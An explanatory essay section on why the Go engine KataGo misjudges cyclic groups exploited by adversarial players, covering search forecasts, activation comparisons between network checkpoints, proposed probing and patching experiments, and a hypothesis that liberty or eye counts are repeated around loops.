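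By contrast, a ring attack described on the project's page *Iterated adversarial training* won 91.5 per cent of its games at 512 visits but only 5 per cent at 4,096. This drop might mean that KataGo can work out the danger with more search, or only that this adversary never learned to set deeper traps. KataGo's win rate against one adversary is therefore a poor measure of how well it understands rings in general.

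### An error in the value estimates

The search results also help to distinguish errors in the policy head from errors in the value head. If the policy head tended to ignore rings but the value head correctly rated doomed ones as lost, the search would begin with the bad moves that the policy head preferred, and the value head would immediately rate the resulting positions as lost. The search would soon turn to other moves. It might still take a while to find a saving move with a very low policy probability, but it would not keep rating KataGo as winning.

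KataGo often predicted a win with more than 99 per cent confidence while its opponent surrounded its cyclic group, and in many of the test positions it still preferred losing moves after tens of thousands of visits. The network's value estimates must have been misleading in at least some of the positions it searched, which supports the view that KataGo misread the board. When a deeper search did evaluate the position correctly, KataGo usually switched to a move that kept it ahead, as one would expect from a system trying to win.

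The evidence is weaker on the network's own goal, because the search is explicitly programmed to pick winning moves. The network's policy head could have an unhelpful tendency in addition to receiving or sharing a mistaken judgement about the ring.

The forecasts also don't show where in the network the mistake begins. The value head comes after 40 blocks of processing. An early layer might miscount the ring's liberties, or a later one might detect an eye that doesn't exist. The network might also compute the right answer but fail to use it in the final estimate. In each case KataGo could output the same 99 per cent chance of winning.

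## What changes inside the network when one stone breaks the loop?

KataGo's forecasts show that it misjudged the positions in which it lost its rings, but not which feature of those positions misled it. A typical lost ring is also large, has too few eyes and is caught up with enemy stones both inside and outside the loop. To isolate the effect of the loop, Wang and colleagues changed a stone or two so that the ring no longer closed, kept everything else that affects the result the same, and compared KataGo's judgement of the two boards. They also compared the activations inside the network, and their results are the only published look inside KataGo as it misjudges a ring.

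### Cutting a ring without freeing the stones inside

Removing a stone from a ring usually changes the fight as well as the shape, because the stones inside may escape through the gap. A crosscut, a two-by-two square of stones in which each player holds two diagonally opposite points, avoids this problem. Diagonal points are not adjacent, so neither player's stones are connected there, and neither player can connect them later because the square has no empty points.

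The small black ring below is the one used earlier to show how a ring with one eye can die. In the second diagram, a white stone replaces the black stone at the ring's top left corner.

```
Closed                  Cut
.  O  O  O  O  .        .  O  O  O  O  .
O  X  X  X  X  O        O  O  X  X  X  O
O  X  O  .  X  O        O  X  O  .  X  O
O  X  X  X  X  O        O  X  X  X  X  O
.  O  O  O  O  .        .  O  O  O  O  .
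```

The nine remaining black stones are still one connected group, but its two ends now touch only diagonally. The group still has one liberty, the empty point inside, and White captures it whoever moves first. The white stone inside still cannot escape, so a player who counts liberties and eyes reaches the same verdict on both boards. The rings that KataGo loses are much larger, and these diagrams show only how the edit works.

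David Wu made edits like this to positions where the adversary had caused KataGo to misjudge a ring. In many of them, breaking the loop removed the misjudgement, even when the stones inside stayed surrounded. Of the three cases he used to illustrate the pattern, KataGo consistently misjudged the one in which the surrounding group connected back to itself. It had no trouble with the other two, in which a group surrounded enemy stones without connecting back to itself.

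A reader doubted that the loop could be the whole explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supported his view, since KataGo handles inside liberties correctly until a large loop is present. KataGo also misjudged closed rings whether most of their liberties were on the outside or shared with the stones inside, and it judged the cut versions correctly in both cases.

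Wu did not say how many positions he tested or publish KataGo's forecasts for them, so this is an expert's observation rather than a measured result. But it implies a clear prediction that anyone with KataGo can check.

Other engines make the same mistake. In the comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero's network, Wu recalls finding the same misjudgements in all four independently trained engines he tried. A commenter on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* makes a similar point and explains why the adversary still beats some engines much more often than others. The engines choose differently among almost equally good moves, so one that doesn't detect the danger may still disrupt the trap by accident. The mistake is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of KataGo's training run, although all these engines learned in much the same way.

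### Four pairs of boards

Wang and colleagues prepared four pairs of positions, making the smallest change they could within each pair.

- **Hand-built pair.** The researchers constructed a simple board with few moves available. Swapping the colours of two adjacent stones completes or breaks the ring. The score, the best next moves, and the liberties and status of every group stay the same.
- **Human-game pair.** This position comes from a game that one of the researchers played against KataGo. Changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring. The score changes by at most one point, which does not affect who is winning.
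- **Adversary-game pair.** This position is based on one of the adversary's games against KataGo. Moving a stone by one point either completes the ring or leaves a gap that its owner could still fill.
- **Control pair.** This position comes from the same game as the adversary-game pair, but something has already broken the loop. Moving the most recent stone changes neither the loop nor the state of the game.

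The ring is dead and its owner is losing in the hand-built and human-game pairs, but in the adversary-game pair the ring is alive and KataGo is winning. KataGo's last move in the real game completed the loop on a point that Wang and colleagues wanted to change, so they had it play a nearby connecting move instead.

Many KataGo networks evaluated the two boards very differently in both the hand-built pair and the human-game pair. Wang and colleagues ran these networks without search, so the difference comes from the networks themselves. They call the difference dramatic but don't give the estimated chances of winning. They make no such claim about the adversary-game pair, where a large difference would be surprising because a network that wrongly treats closed rings as safe would still be right about a ring that is alive.

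These results are stronger evidence of misperception than KataGo's forecasts during its lost games. On both boards of the hand-built pair, the ring is dead and its owner loses with best play, so an accurate forecast would be the same for both. The network's forecasts differ widely, so at least one must be wrong. A misdirected goal could explain why an engine leaves a doomed ring undefended, but not why its prediction of the winner depends on a stone that has no effect on the result.

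As with the forecasts in lost games, the value head's estimate may partly reflect an opponent that would also miss the capture. That opponent is a copy of KataGo and would miss it by misjudging the ring in the same way, so this explanation still depends on misperception.

Wang and colleagues found a ring with one stone missing that KataGo also misjudged, and suggest that the network probably treats such a shape as a ring. An empty point in the loop may therefore correct the network's judgement less than an enemy stone there would. This matters for the adversary-game pair, in which the ring's owner can still fill the gap.

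### Measuring the difference, layer by layer

Wang and colleagues recorded activations at the input layer, each of the network's 40 blocks and the final layer before the heads. They numbered these layers in order, with the input as layer 1, so layer 26 is the twenty-fifth block.

The researchers compared Latest with eight other versions of the same network, four saved earlier in training and four later, at roughly equal intervals. The earliest had trained on about 10.8 billion samples and the last on about 12.9 billion. Only the last two, cp559 and cp580, had undergone adversarial training, which KataGo's developers added in December 2022. Both judged some ring positions better than the earlier versions did.

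These networks are different stages of the same training run, so a channel in one can be compared with the channel in the same place in another. If two networks had been trained separately from random weights, there would be no reason to expect their channels to match.

The main measure of change at layer $\ell$ is

$$D_\ell=\frac{\max_{k,x,y}\left|a^{M}_{\ell,k}(x,y)-a^{L}_{\ell,k}(x,y)\right|}{\max_{k,x,y}\left|a^{L}_{\ell,k}(x,y)\right|}$$

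where $a^{L}_{\ell,k}(x,y)$ is Latest's activation in channel $k$ at the point $(x,y)$, and $a^{M}$ is the same activation in the other network. The top line is the largest difference between the two networks anywhere in the layer, and the bottom line is the largest activation in Latest. For example, if Latest's largest activation in a layer is 20 and the largest difference is 5, then $D_\ell$ is 0.25. The division matters because activations tend to grow from one layer to the next. Without it, later layers could appear to change more simply because their numbers are larger.

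A maximum over 92,416 activations can depend on a single extreme value, so Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison after averaging the differences over all 361 points in each channel. A difference of 10 at a single point adds less than 0.03 to this average, while a difference of 1 at every point adds 1. The second comparison therefore picks out channels whose activations change across much of the board.

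### Where the retrained networks differ

These comparisons use the human-game board with the closed ring. On the main measure, all the networks were similar up to about layer 11. After that, cp580 gradually moved away from Latest. The gap became clear at about layer 16 and widened sharply at layers 21 and 22. In the channel-averaged comparison, the networks followed a similar pattern up to layer 21, and the two with adversarial training then separated from the rest.

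The earliest of the nine networks and cp580 are each roughly one billion training samples away from Latest, but the earliest network's activations were much closer to Latest's. This suggests that cp580 changed because of something in its later training, not simply because it had trained for longer.

The comparison cannot separate the effect of adversarial training, the obvious explanation, from that of ordinary training, because cp580 received both together. Only about 0.08 per cent of its new self-play games started from ring positions, and the rest were ordinary games. Wang and colleagues do not report the same layer-by-layer curves for a board without a ring, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was specific to rings and how much would also appear in an ordinary position.

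Wang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may have had little effect on the early layers, which would mean that KataGo's misjudgement happens in the later ones, perhaps around layer 21. This is plausible, but training can correct a mistake in a different layer from the one where it began. Suppose an early layer produces an inflated liberty count for every large ring. Training could leave that layer unchanged and adjust a later one so that the count has no effect when a ring is present. The early activations would then hardly change, even though they contained the original error.

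The measure could also miss an important change in an early layer if that change were small compared with the layer's largest activation. Later layers can amplify small differences, especially in quantities that many of them use.

### Two channels at layer 26

The layer-by-layer measures reduce each layer to one number. To see which channels were responsible, Wang and colleagues compared Latest with cp580 again on the closed ring from the human game, plotting the differences at all 361 points for each of the 256 channels in layer 26. Most channels were similar. Two or three differed across the whole board, most clearly the ones they label M4 and K15. Layer 25 had no such differences. A few channels in much earlier layers did change across the board, but the activations in those layers differed very little overall.

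They then used Latest alone and compared its activations on the two boards of each pair. M4 and K15 stood out again.

| Pair | Ring | Change between the boards | Difference in M4 and K15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | Dead | Loop closed or broken | Strong |
| Human game | Dead | Loop closed or broken | Strong |
| Adversary game | Alive | Loop closed or left with a gap | Visible but fainter |
| Control | Already broken | Loop unaffected | Nothing unusual |

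In the human game, breaking the ring with one stone changed the same channels that further adversarial training changed. On the closed ring, this training moved these channels' activations towards the values that Latest produced when the ring was broken, as one would expect if the training had taught the network to treat the closed ring more like a broken one.

M4 and K15 did not respond to the control edit, which rules out the trivial explanation that any change to a stone in this part of the board affects them.

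M4 and K15 are unlikely to be chance findings. Among more than 10,000 channels (42 layers of 256), a few will look unusual in any single comparison, but these two appeared both in a comparison of two networks and in comparisons of boards from three different sources. These tests were not all independent, though. The network comparison and one position comparison both used the human-game board with the closed ring, and the adversary-game and control pairs come from the same game.

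The sample is also small, with four pairs of boards, and the comparisons within each pair use only Latest. A study of Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo might show whether engines that make the same mistake have similar channels.

### The result of the game or the safety of the ring?

The changes in M4 and K15 covered the whole board, although the edit involved only one or two stones. This can happen because, by layer 26, information about a stone has passed through enough convolutions to reach every point, and global pooling can also shift a whole channel at once. A change across the whole board therefore doesn't show what the channel represents.

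These channels may encode which player the network expects to win. If Latest predicts a win with the closed ring and a loss with the broken one, any channel that tracks the expected winner will differ between the two boards. Such a channel would reflect the network's misjudgement without carrying information specific to the ring.

Leela Zero provides a precedent, and its largest network has 40 blocks and 256 channels, the same as Latest. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* analysed the weights of its value head and found that the network stored information about who was winning in checkerboard patterns, spreading a single forecast for the whole game over many points. KataGo's network differs in other ways, including its use of global pooling, so this finding shows only that such channels can exist.

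Alternatively, M4 and K15 could represent the safety of the ring, or they could only detect that a group forms a closed loop. The available results test the loop-detection idea better. If the channels only detected loops, they should respond about as strongly to a live ring as to a dead one, but they changed less in the adversary-game pair. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the ring was alive anyway, so the loop had less influence on the network's evaluation. Another explanation is that the network treated the incomplete ring as nearly closed, which would have reduced the contrast between the two boards.

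Wang and colleagues also found that the sign of the activations depended on whose turn it was. A channel that only recorded the presence of a loop would not be expected to change sign. The value and ownership heads both predict from a player's point of view, so a channel that tracked the likely winner or the safety of a player's stones could change sign with the turn. So could a channel that distinguished the current player's loops from the opponent's.

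The four pairs can't separate the expected result from the status of the ring, because no pair changes one without the other. In the hand-built and human-game positions, the ring's owner wins if the ring is saved and loses if it is lost. In the adversary-game pair, the ring is alive and its owner is winning on both boards. The control pair's edit should change neither judgement.

A better test would use a position in which the ring's owner wins even if the opponent captures the ring, as happened in Pelrine's one loss to JBXKata005. If breaking the loop on such a board changed M4 and K15 but not the predicted winner, they would be more likely to represent the ring than the result. The ownership head could provide another check. If breaking the loop changed its forecast for the ring's stones and the points around them but not for distant areas, the network's error would be about those stones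 and not only about the game as a whole.

Even if M4 and K15 encode only the network's overall evaluation, its evaluations of the two boards had already diverged by layer 26, with 15 blocks left before the value head. The final stage of the network is therefore unlikely to be the only source of the mistake.

### Testing whether the channels cause the mistake

A channel can respond to a ring without affecting KataGo's forecast. Researchers can test whether it affects the forecast by changing its activations while the network runs, a method called activation patching. For example, they could run Latest on the hand-built board with the broken ring and save the activations of channels M4 and K15. They could then run it on the closed ring, substitute the saved activations in those two channels, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

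Copying the two channels' activations from the board with the broken ring into the board with the closed ring would alter 722 of the 92,416 activations in layer 26, less than 1 per cent. If the value head then gave nearly the same forecast for both boards, the two channels would account for most of the difference between them. If the forecast hardly changed, other channels would account for most of it. The reverse experiment could copy the closed ring's activations into the board with the broken ring to test whether they are enough to cause the mistake.

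*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* used activation patching to study ladders, a capturing pattern in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board. A stone in the group's path can let it escape, so the network has to detect such stones from a distance. The study found that a single channel in one of Leela Zero's early layers had a very large effect on its judgement of ladders.

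Wang and colleagues did not do this with KataGo. They identify M4 and K15 as promising targets for further study and possibly for changes that would make the network more robust. They also say these channels may not be the root cause of the error, since the networks begin to differ before layer 26. In 2023, the team said in the comments on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* that it planned to study the mechanism in more detail.

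Patching would also not show what the channels represent. If M4 and K15 carried the expected result of the game, changing them would change the forecast. To learn whether the channels represent the ring's safety instead, researchers would need to patch them in positions where the ring dies but its owner wins, or the ring lives but its owner loses.

### A correct signal could be missing from the comparison

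Subtracting one board's activations from the other's shows only where they differ. In the hand-built pair, the ring is dead on both boards and has the same number of liberties. A channel that correctly encoded either fact would have much the same value on both, so the subtraction would remove it.

Latest could therefore contain both an accurate signal that the ring was dead and a misleading one that depended on the loop, with the plots showing only the misleading one. Some part of the network would then have the information needed to judge the ring correctly. This would not necessarily mean KataGo had a misdirected goal, since the value head might just give the wrong signal more weight.

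The activation comparisons can't show whether KataGo ever computes the correct liberty count or group status, because they would miss one that stays the same on both boards. Researchers would have to look for these quantities directly, for example by training a probe on many positions in which they vary.

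## Have liberties and group status been read directly from a Go network?

No published study appears to have trained probes to read liberties or group status from a Go network on cyclic positions. The team behind the attack planned to study the mechanism but does not seem to have published that work as of October 2026, and its main follow-up paper, by Tseng and colleagues, tested new attacks and defences. A few studies have looked inside Go networks on ordinary positions, and they show how an experiment on cyclic groups could work. KataGo's inputs and outputs also provide part of the answer.

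### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a formula that researchers fit to a network's activations to predict a particular fact about the position. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe learns. For example, to predict whether the stone at the point $(x,y)$ is in atari, a probe could compute

$$\hat p(x,y)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-b-\sum_{k} w_k\,a_{\ell,k}(x,y)\bigr)}$$

where $a_{\ell,k}(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $k$ in layer $\ell$ at that point. Researchers choose the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$ to fit positions where they already know the answer. The result lies between 0 and 1. To predict a number, such as a liberty count, they can fit the weighted sum $b+\sum_k w_k a_{\ell,k}(x,y)$ directly.

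Probes are kept simple because a large classifier could count the liberties itself from the positions of the stones, so its success would reveal little about the network. A weighted sum of the network's activations at one point can't trace a group across the board, so if it gives the right count, the information must already have been at that point.

A probe can score well on a fact the network never worked out. Researchers should run the same probe on the raw input to check whether the fact is already readable there. They should also try a network of the same design with random weights, because even random layers mix information from neighbouring points. Shuffling the labels shows how much the probe can achieve by memorising its examples. The test positions should come from different games than the training positions, because successive positions in one game share nearly all their stones.

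Probing for group status has another problem. Large groups usually live, so a probe trained on ordinary games could predict status fairly well from size alone. It would then label a large dead ring as alive, regardless of what the network had computed.

Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the information is present. Later layers may give it no weight. Activation patching can test whether the information affects the output, and researchers can express the effect as

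$$E=\frac{q_{\text{patched}}-q_{\text{original}}}{q_{\text{source}}-q_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $q$ is some output of the network, such as the logarithm of a move's probability. The source is the board that supplies the copied activations, and the original is the board that receives them. $E$ is 0 if the copied activations made no difference to $q$, and 1 if they account for the whole difference in $q$ between the two boards.

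### The channel behind Leela Zero's ladders

The 2023 study of ladders in Leela Zero is the closest published template for such a test. It used 50 pairs of boards showing the start of a ladder. One board in each pair had a stone further along the diagonal that would let the fleeing group escape. Leela Zero's policy head gave the move that continues the chase a typical probability of 39.7 per cent without this stone and 3.4 per cent with it.

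The study then copied activations from the boards with the extra stone into the runs without it. Copying only channel 118 in the first five layers (1,805 numbers) gave an effect of 79.9 per cent, compared with 15.7 per cent for the next most important channel. On these averages, changing channel 118 cut the probability of continuing the chase from about 40 per cent to about 6 per cent.

The channel does not detect ladders, however. When the researcher moved a stone to remove the ladder, the policy head's output changed completely but channel 118 hardly changed. It seems to register stones that could block a ladder, whether or not there is one on the board. Without this test, the researcher could easily have mislabeled the channel, and the same could happen with the two channels in KataGo's layer 26 that respond to closed rings.

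A ring's status may not pass through such a bottleneck. A ladder depends on whether a stone lies on a particular diagonal, whereas a ring's fate depends on its eyes, its liberties and the strength of all the groups around it. The study listed atari recognition as an open problem and suggested that solving it might explain the attack on KataGo. Two colleagues had started to look at it, but the study gave no results.

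### The liberty counts in KataGo's input

The ladder study used Leela Zero partly because KataGo's input already contains information about ladders. KataGo's input also contains information about liberties. The 18 yes-or-no maps that Wu lists include maps of groups with one, two or three liberties, but none for four or more, so the network has to work out larger counts. Other maps mark stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder and areas where an algorithm can prove that a player's groups are safe, but none marks dead groups.

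Leela Zero's input contains only the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and whose turn it is. Its users found positions in which it failed to detect that a large group was in atari or about to be. Wang and colleagues describe such errors as occurring with very large groups in slightly unusual situations that an intermediate human player would judge correctly. David Wu found that networks counted the liberties of small groups with little trouble but did poorly on large, sprawling ones. As far as he could tell, these blind spots disappeared when he added liberty counts to the input.

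KataGo's input marked groups with two liberties, but it still often lost large groups to the adversary's earlier method by filling one of their last two liberties. The liberty counts therefore did not remove every mistake about groups short of liberties.

The six short traps that Wang and colleagues tested support the same conclusion. In every trap, the capture was three moves away. Each move can fill only one liberty, so unless KataGo filled some itself, the group had at most three left. KataGo's input would then have contained the exact liberty count, but KataGo still chose losing moves.

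The error in those positions was therefore probably not a miscount of the empty points next to the ring. A group with two liberties can be safe if both are eyes, or if the opponent can't fill one of them without losing stones. The network may have counted correctly but wrongly treated those points as ones the opponent could not fill, or later layers may have given the count too little weight.

This also limits what a probe could show, since one that identified groups in atari from KataGo's activations might only be recovering one of the input maps. A liberty probe would be more informative for groups with four or more liberties, or in Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which have to compute every liberty count from the stones.

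### Fighting liberties

Commenting on the ladder study, Wu said he would expect a strong network to track what he calls fighting liberties, roughly the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture the group. The literal number of liberties may therefore be the wrong thing to look for.

He gives the example of a group with two literal liberties, one of which is an eye. An opposing stone played on the other liberty would put itself in atari, so the opponent has to make a connecting move first. The opponent then fills that liberty and finally plays in the eye, which is legal only because it captures the group. The capture takes three moves, so the group has three fighting liberties.

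The count can also depend on which opposing group is in the race. Wu gives the example of a group with four fighting liberties against one neighbour and six against another, because some of the opponent's preparatory moves are necessary in only one of the races. If the outcome depends on a ko, the count may not be a whole number.

A network could misjudge the race even if a probe found the literal liberty count in it, and if the probe failed, the network might still be calculating something more useful. A better target would be the number of moves the opponent needs to capture the group when its owner plays elsewhere, which researchers could work out exactly for simple positions.

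Wu recommends studying eyes first. A network only has to distinguish between no eyes, one eye and two or more, while liberty counts can be much larger and their importance depends on the surrounding groups. In the training games, groups with two or more eyes almost always survive, whatever surrounds them. If the network mistakenly counted two eyes for a ring, it should therefore predict that the ring was safe almost regardless of the rest of the board. If it overestimated the ring's liberties instead, its prediction should depend more on the surrounding groups, because having many liberties is little help against opposing groups that have two eyes and so cannot be captured.

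Wu says that in his own experiments with several engines, the errors also affected eyes. His explanation is that the network may count the same eye or liberty repeatedly around the loop. That would cause errors in both counts, so a probe for eyes would test the explanation with fewer complications.

### Probes trained on annotated games

The most extensive published probing of Go networks used comments from human teachers. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected about 10,000 games that volunteers had reviewed for weaker players. They trained probes on every layer of two networks, ELF OpenGo and a weaker network trained to imitate human moves.

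Some of their labels came from applying rules to the board, such as a check for whether a position contained an eye. Others recorded whether the reviewer's comment contained a particular Go term. For comparison, the researchers used 60 common words, most of which had no special meaning in Go.

They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the probe scores a random position with the label higher than a random position without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

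| Label | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes, cuts, ladders and walls found by rules (average) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Comment contains "ko" | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Comment contains "atari" | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Comment contains "eye" | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Comment contains "alive" | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Comment contains "opponents" (control word) | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Go terms were on average easier to predict than the control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from one with random weights. The networks' activations therefore contain information related to these concepts.

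The probes did not come close to reading group status, however. A comment containing "alive" may be about any group on the board, and may say that the group is not alive. Reviewers also leave out facts they think are obvious. A low score for "alive" could therefore come from these noisy labels rather than a gap in the network.

Tomlin and colleagues' rule for eyes is accurate, but it never counts the whole interior of a cyclic group as an eye. It counts an empty area as an eye only if stones of one colour enclose it and it contains no enemy stones, and a cyclic group always has enemy stones inside its loop. To judge the group, a network has to decide whether those stones are dead and whether the space they occupy will become an eye.

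The atari results also need care because the imitation network's input sorted stones by their number of liberties, and so already contained part of the answer. ELF OpenGo scored slightly higher without liberties in its input. Tomlin and colleagues say that differences between the inputs may explain some of the gaps between the networks. They describe probing as fundamentally correlational and make no claim about whether either network uses these concepts to choose its moves.

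In 2017, before he released KataGo, Wu found something closer to group status. He plotted activations from a small network that he had trained only to predict the next move in human games, and some of the maps looked to him like forecasts of which player would own each part of the board. He is a strong player, but he judged the maps by eye and did not test them on cyclic groups. Still, they suggest that a network can learn to represent territory without being trained on ownership, so researchers might find a similar representation in Leela Zero.

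### Ownership as a built-in probe

KataGo's ownership head is already close to a linear probe. As Wu describes it, the head combines the final layer's activations at each point into a weighted sum and converts the result to a number between −1 and 1. Unlike a probe that researchers add later, it trained together with the rest of the network. The ownership part of the training loss is

$$L_{\text{own}}=-\frac{1.5}{b^2}\sum_{\text{points}}\;\sum_{\text{players}} o\,\ln\hat o$$

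where $b$ is the width of the board, $o$ is 1 for the player who finally owned the point and 0 for the other, and $\hat o$ is the probability that the network gave to that player. For a shared point, $o$ is 0.5 for each player. The 361 points of a full board together have the same weight, 1.5, as the prediction of who wins.

If KataGo output a value of 0.9 at the stones of a doomed ring, it would be giving the ring's owner a 95 per cent chance of holding those points at the end of the game. The error would then be in its judgement of the ring itself.

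No ownership maps of cyclic positions seem to have been published, although producing them would take little more than running KataGo on the boards Wang and colleagues have already prepared. Wu's paper shows ownership maps for an ordinary position, and researchers still use ownership forecasts to study how groups affect one another. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) combines these forecasts with liberty counts to build a network of links between groups and disputed areas. It checks its results against Leela Zero to make sure they reflect the game and not the quirks of one engine, but this would probably miss an error about cyclic groups, because other engines misjudge them too.

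An ownership map also inherits any blind spot that both sides shared in self-play. Because it comes at the end of the network, it can't show where an error began.

Researchers could get around the second problem by applying the ownership head to the activations after each earlier block. The Leela Zero study did this with the policy head and found that the output was noisier in earlier layers and came to resemble the network's final choice only after about layer 30. With KataGo, the same method might show whether the forecast for a ring changes from dead to safe in later blocks, or is safe as soon as it is readable.

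### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would need positions in which a ring's status varies independently of the features that usually accompany it. Researchers could surround each ring with groups that already have two eyes, which would let them prove whether the ring was dead without relying on an engine. They could make a second version of each board in which a crosscut breaks the loop. They would also vary the ring's size, its liberties and eyes, and whether its owner would still win the game after losing it. Some rings should be undecided with the owner to move, so that the policy head has a saving move to find.

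Part of this material exists. For KataGo's adversarial training, Wu spent several hours making sets of positions in which the same group appears with different numbers of liberties or eyes. Tseng and colleagues' later adversaries produced rings with other outlines and interior shapes, which would be useful for testing whether a probe works beyond its training examples.

The experiment would use two status probes at every layer. Researchers would train the first only on ordinary groups, to find how the network normally represents a group as alive or dead, and then apply it to rings. They would train the second on rings and test it on rings of different shapes, to look for any accurate signal of status, even one the network does not use for ordinary groups. They would then adjust the activations at the ring's stones until the first probe's output changed from "alive" to "dead", and let the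 remaining layers run.

| Test | Network never works out that the ring is dead | Network works it out but later layers override it | Network forecasts the loss but pursues another goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-group probe on a dead ring | "Alive" throughout | "Dead" in some middle layers, then "alive" | "Dead" up to the last layer |
| Probe trained on rings | No better than the controls | Accurate in some layers | Accurate up to the last layer |
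| Ownership and value heads | Ring survives, owner wins | Ring survives, owner wins | Ring dies, owner loses |
| Moves after changing the signal to "dead" on an undecided ring | Policy head turns to defence | Policy head turns to defence | Little change |

The table assumes that losing the ring would lose the game. In the first two cases, KataGo misreads the position, because the forecasts that reach its search are wrong. Wang and colleagues' results on the hand-built and human-game pairs conflict with the third case, since the value forecast depended on a cut that didn't affect the winner. Those results can't be used to distinguish between the first two cases.

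Some results would be less conclusive than others. If the probe trained on rings failed, the network might still represent their status in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. If changing the signal had no effect, the researchers might have changed a correlate of status instead of the quantity that the later layers use.

The second case has a precedent in chess. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined the policy network of the chess engine Leela and found puzzles that intermediate layers solved but the final output got wrong. The paper traced the errors to a learned preference for safe moves and recovered most of the lost solutions by adjusting the activations to counter that preference. It also showed that the network's training target would have put almost all its weight on the correct move, so the fault was in what the network had learned, not in its training objective.

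## How could a network miscount a loop?

In a 2023 online discussion, David Wu, KataGo's developer, proposed a mechanism that would make a network misjudge rings but still judge almost every other group correctly. In his view, the network adds up a group's liberties by passing partial counts from stone to stone, and on a ring the counts keep going round and include the same liberties again. Nobody has yet published evidence of such counts in KataGo's activations, so the case for the idea rests on how convolutional networks work and on how several Go engines behave.

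### Partial counts that move from stone to stone

The liberties of a large group may lie at opposite ends of the board. Each convolution moves information only one point, so the network can count the liberties only by relaying information over many layers. Wu compares this to a game of telephone, except that training adjusts each step of the relay separately.

He suggests that some channels might hold a running count for each direction. Suppose a black stone has an empty point directly above it. If a count of 3 arrives from the east, the next layer passes 4 on to the west, and if a count of 1 arrives from the west, it passes 2 on to the east. Once the counts have travelled through the whole group, the network can get the group's total by adding up the counts that reached the stone from all sides, plus the stone's own liberties.

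This works on any group without a loop, because there is only one route between any two stones, so the count at each stone includes each liberty once. In a cyclic group there are two routes between stones on the loop, one in each direction, and nothing marks where a count has returned to its start.

### An illustration with twelve stones

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements from KataGo. Take a group of twelve stones, numbered 1 to 12 along its length, with four liberties. Each liberty touches one stone, and they are at stones 1, 4, 7 and 10. Let $n_i$ be 1 if stone $i$ has a liberty and 0 if it does not. After $t$ layers, $A_i(t)$ is the count that has reached stone $i$ from the lower-numbered side, and $B_i(t)$ is the count from the other side. Both start at 0, and each layer applies

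$$A_i(t+1)=A_{i-1}(t)+n_{i-1},\qquad B_i(t+1)=B_{i+1}(t)+n_{i+1}$$

The network's total at stone $i$ is $A_i+B_i+n_i$. In a straight chain, stones 1 and 12 each have a neighbour on only one side, and the missing neighbour always contributes 0. In a ring, stones 1 and 12 are neighbours. The totals at stone 6, which has no liberty of its own, are as follows.

| Layers | Total on the chain | Total on the ring |
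|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 24 | 4 | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| 36 | 4 | 12 + 12 = 24 |

On the chain, the total reaches 4 and stays there. On the ring, the total is also correct after six layers, when the two counts have met on the far side. At the seventh layer the counts start to overlap and the total becomes 5. After 36 layers, each count has made three laps and reached 12. Latest has 40 blocks, enough for three laps even if a count moved only one stone per block.

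Stopping the relay at the sixth layer would correct the count for this ring but make it wrong for other groups. A chain of 40 stones can need 39 layers, while the relay around a ring of 30 has to stop after 15. Every position goes through the same layers, so the network would have to detect the ring and its length before it could stop in time. Wu points out that the network could instead attach extra information to each count, such as where its liberties came from or which parts of the loop it has already covered. This uses more of the network's capacity and is harder to learn.

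The problem is specific to counting. If the network only needed to know whether the group had any liberties, a "yes" could pass around the ring any number of times without changing.

A real network would not count this neatly. A liberty inside a ring of only twelve stones would touch at least two of them, so the network would count it more than once even in a single lap. The layers could also limit how large the count grows. The hypothesis requires only that the network overestimate the liberties by enough to make a doomed ring look safe.

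Small rings should cause no trouble. The stones around a one-point eye also form a loop, but a few layers can cover the whole shape, and such shapes appear in almost every game. The network also has to recognise them to determine whether a group has two eyes.

### The same error with eyes

A network could count eyes in the same way, and a miscount there would do more damage. Suppose the ring has a single eye, next to stone 12. After six layers, a count of one eye reaches stone 6 from each side, so the total is two, even though neither count has gone all the way around the ring. On the straight chain, the count reaches stone 6 from one side only, so the total is one.

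If the network counted a second eye that the ring doesn't have, the ring would look safe whatever surrounded it, whereas overcounting its liberties would not have that effect. The eye explanation therefore fits better with KataGo's forecasts of near-certain victory in positions where the adversary's surrounding stones are secure.

The miscount needs an eye to start with, because counting around a ring cannot turn zero eyes into two. KataGo may infer one, since it tends to treat the adversary's stones inside the ring as dead, and the space they occupy would then look like a future eye. If so, rings with no prospect of an eye should fool the network less, and researchers could test this by editing positions.

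Both versions would be straightforward cases of misperception, because the network represents the board incorrectly and the value head gives an evaluation that would be reasonable if that representation were correct.

### Why training would leave the error in place

Wu argues that training didn't correct the error because it hardly ever matters. He estimates that large rings that aren't safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games. In top professional play, he says, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. A method that counts correctly in more than 99.9 per cent of games is very good, and replacing it would take up capacity that the network can use for common situations.

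If only 0.1 per cent of the 56.6 million games used to train Latest contained a ring, that would still be more than 56,000 games. But many of them would reinforce the error, because a ring that both copies of KataGo wrongly evaluate as safe usually survives.

KataGo's developers began starting a few tenths of a per cent of self-play games from ring positions, and within two months the network's predictions for many rings had changed dramatically. Wu also infers from this that rings must have been much rarer in earlier self-play. This is good evidence that rings were scarce, but it is little evidence of how the network counts, because extra examples would help to correct almost any kind of error.

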